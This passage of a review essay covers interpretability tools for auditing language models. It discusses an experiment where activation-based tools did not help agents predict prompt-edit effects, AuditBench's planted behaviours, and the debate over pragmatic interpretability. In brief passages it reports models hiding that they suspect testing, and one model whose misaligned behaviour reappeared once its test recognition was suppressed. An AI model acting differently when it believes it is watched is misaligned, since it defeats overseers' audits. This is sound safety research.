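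The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for Gemma, including those from two other agents.

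| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two considerably lowered Gemini's. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. To look for a gain, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call covered, and had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings overnight. But all three agents were strong, and weaker receivers have often gained more from explanations, so the result may not hold for a weaker agent.

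The tools did affect Claude's answers, which changed on 8% to 16% of the claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Most changes were towards predicting that the edit would make no difference. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

One reason for the failure is that the tools' output rarely connected causes to effects, although it nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question. The natural-language autoencoder gave the agent an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%) of the 479 claims where the edit mattered. Reading the description of every word, instead of only the ones the agent had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims but also for 30%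 of the false ones, and adding them to the prediction based on the conversation improved its score by only 0.001.

In one example, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions of what Gemma was "thinking about" were about giving examples of famous streamers, which was reasonable, since xqc is one. But they drew the agent's attention away from the cause, and it lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

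### Why the tools help in some tests

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with earlier tests on planted behaviour, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. They cite AuditBench as an example, but its activation-based tools clearly helped on only one of four groups of models. The two results therefore conflict less than they first appear to, but the remaining difference still needs an explanation.

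Their main explanation is that planted behaviour leaves unusual traces. In one well-known test, a model has learned to keep a secret word. An auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out one that doesn't appear in the conversation. This doesn't work for the Twitch example, because the cause is already in the prompt, along with hundreds of other words that might have mattered.

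The Pando results support this explanation, even though the behaviour in that test was planted too. Every prompt showed all the facts that a rule could use, so there was no foreign concept to notice, and sparse autoencoders didn't help. Whether the answer is missing from the prompt seems to matter more than whether somebody planted the behaviour. In AuditBench, however, the tougher confession training made the tools unhelpful even though the models still had planted behaviour. Any traces of it were evidently too weak, or too hard for Haiku to interpret.

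The choice of tools may also matter. All three tools in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment describe activations, while the ones that helped in Pando estimate how much each part of the input influences the output, which is much closer to what a claim about an edit requires. A natural next step would be to test gradient-based methods on the same claims, though circuit tracing is also meant to follow influence through a network and it didn't help in Pando.

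The agents in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment could only read. They weren't allowed to edit the prompt, because that would produce the answer, or to change activations, because that would nearly do the same. This restriction makes the test fair, but in ordinary practice an investigator would use a tool to form a hypothesis and then check it by experiment. It also means nobody knows the best achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

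### Testing tools on questions with known answers

An obvious objection to the experiment is that nobody needs a tool for it, since anyone can rename the two parameters and see whether that prevents the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and say that success on their test would not be useful in itself.

They reply that the tools are most needed where nobody can check the answer. For example, developers have used them to investigate whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Without a way to check, it's hard to decide how much to trust the tool. A test therefore needs questions of the same form whose answers are known. If a tool can't explain ordinary behaviour, there is little reason to trust its explanation of hidden behaviour.

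This is a good reply to the charge that the test is pointless, but it doesn't make the test a good substitute for every use. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is only as good as the overlap between the causes that prompt edits can reveal and the causes that investigators look for. Whether a model represents the idea of being tested is also a different question from whether that idea caused its behaviour. The tools usually mentioned the relevant concepts but failed to connect them, so the result is stronger evidence against using the tools for the second question than for the first.

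Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, at least six out of ten attempts included the published cause among the first three guesses. This weakens another defence of the tools, that they are meant to suggest explanations, not to decide between them. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have included hints by accident. The four cases also provide little evidence about investigations that begin without any known behaviour to explain, which is how an audit usually starts.

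### Should practical use decide what counts as progress?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, argues for judging interpretability research by results on measurable tasks. The team previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now prefers proxy tasks, which researchers can measure today and which should track progress towards a real goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to that goal.

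The argument draws on the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the researchers measured how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations with few features. They improved the scores but couldn't say how a given amount of error would affect any use of them. They learned more by testing predictions about tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on the features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

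They also describe a practical success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero in tests by the AI company Anthropic, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of direction, gives this as an example of a simple method that worked better than more complex ones. The method is also an intervention, so Karvonen and colleagues' rules would have excluded it.

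Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks understanding a mechanism helps researchers see which changes would break a safety method, and that many practical methods will certainly break at some point. He also argues that progress toward full understanding can be measured, as practical work can. Researchers can check whether the circuits they find in a network are simple and account for its behaviour, and there is plenty of room to improve on both.

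A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that thinking about impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, let alone planned for uses within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the practical approach appealing but "quietly broken".

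A contributor to an earlier debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, proposed a less restrictive standard. Research should either become more useful for some task over time or come with a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. The second option leaves room for basic science. The standard also fits Gao's position better than a demand for immediate gains would, since he is claiming something about which methods will still work later.

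Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also avoid relying on one score in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They place the gain in people's simulation accuracy alongside faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity. They write that the usefulness of current methods for AI safety "remains debated" and that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is largely untested. They also write that current tools don't clearly help agents, but they cite Karvonen and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

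Nanda's team has the better argument about tools that people already use. If a company relies on an activation oracle to audit a model, the possibility that such research will matter in ten years doesn't justify the audit. Gao's argument is stronger for research that isn't yet meant for practical use. A failed task can still help that research if someone finds out why it failed. Zhong and colleagues, for example, found that the logit lens mostly showed which facts were in the prompt.
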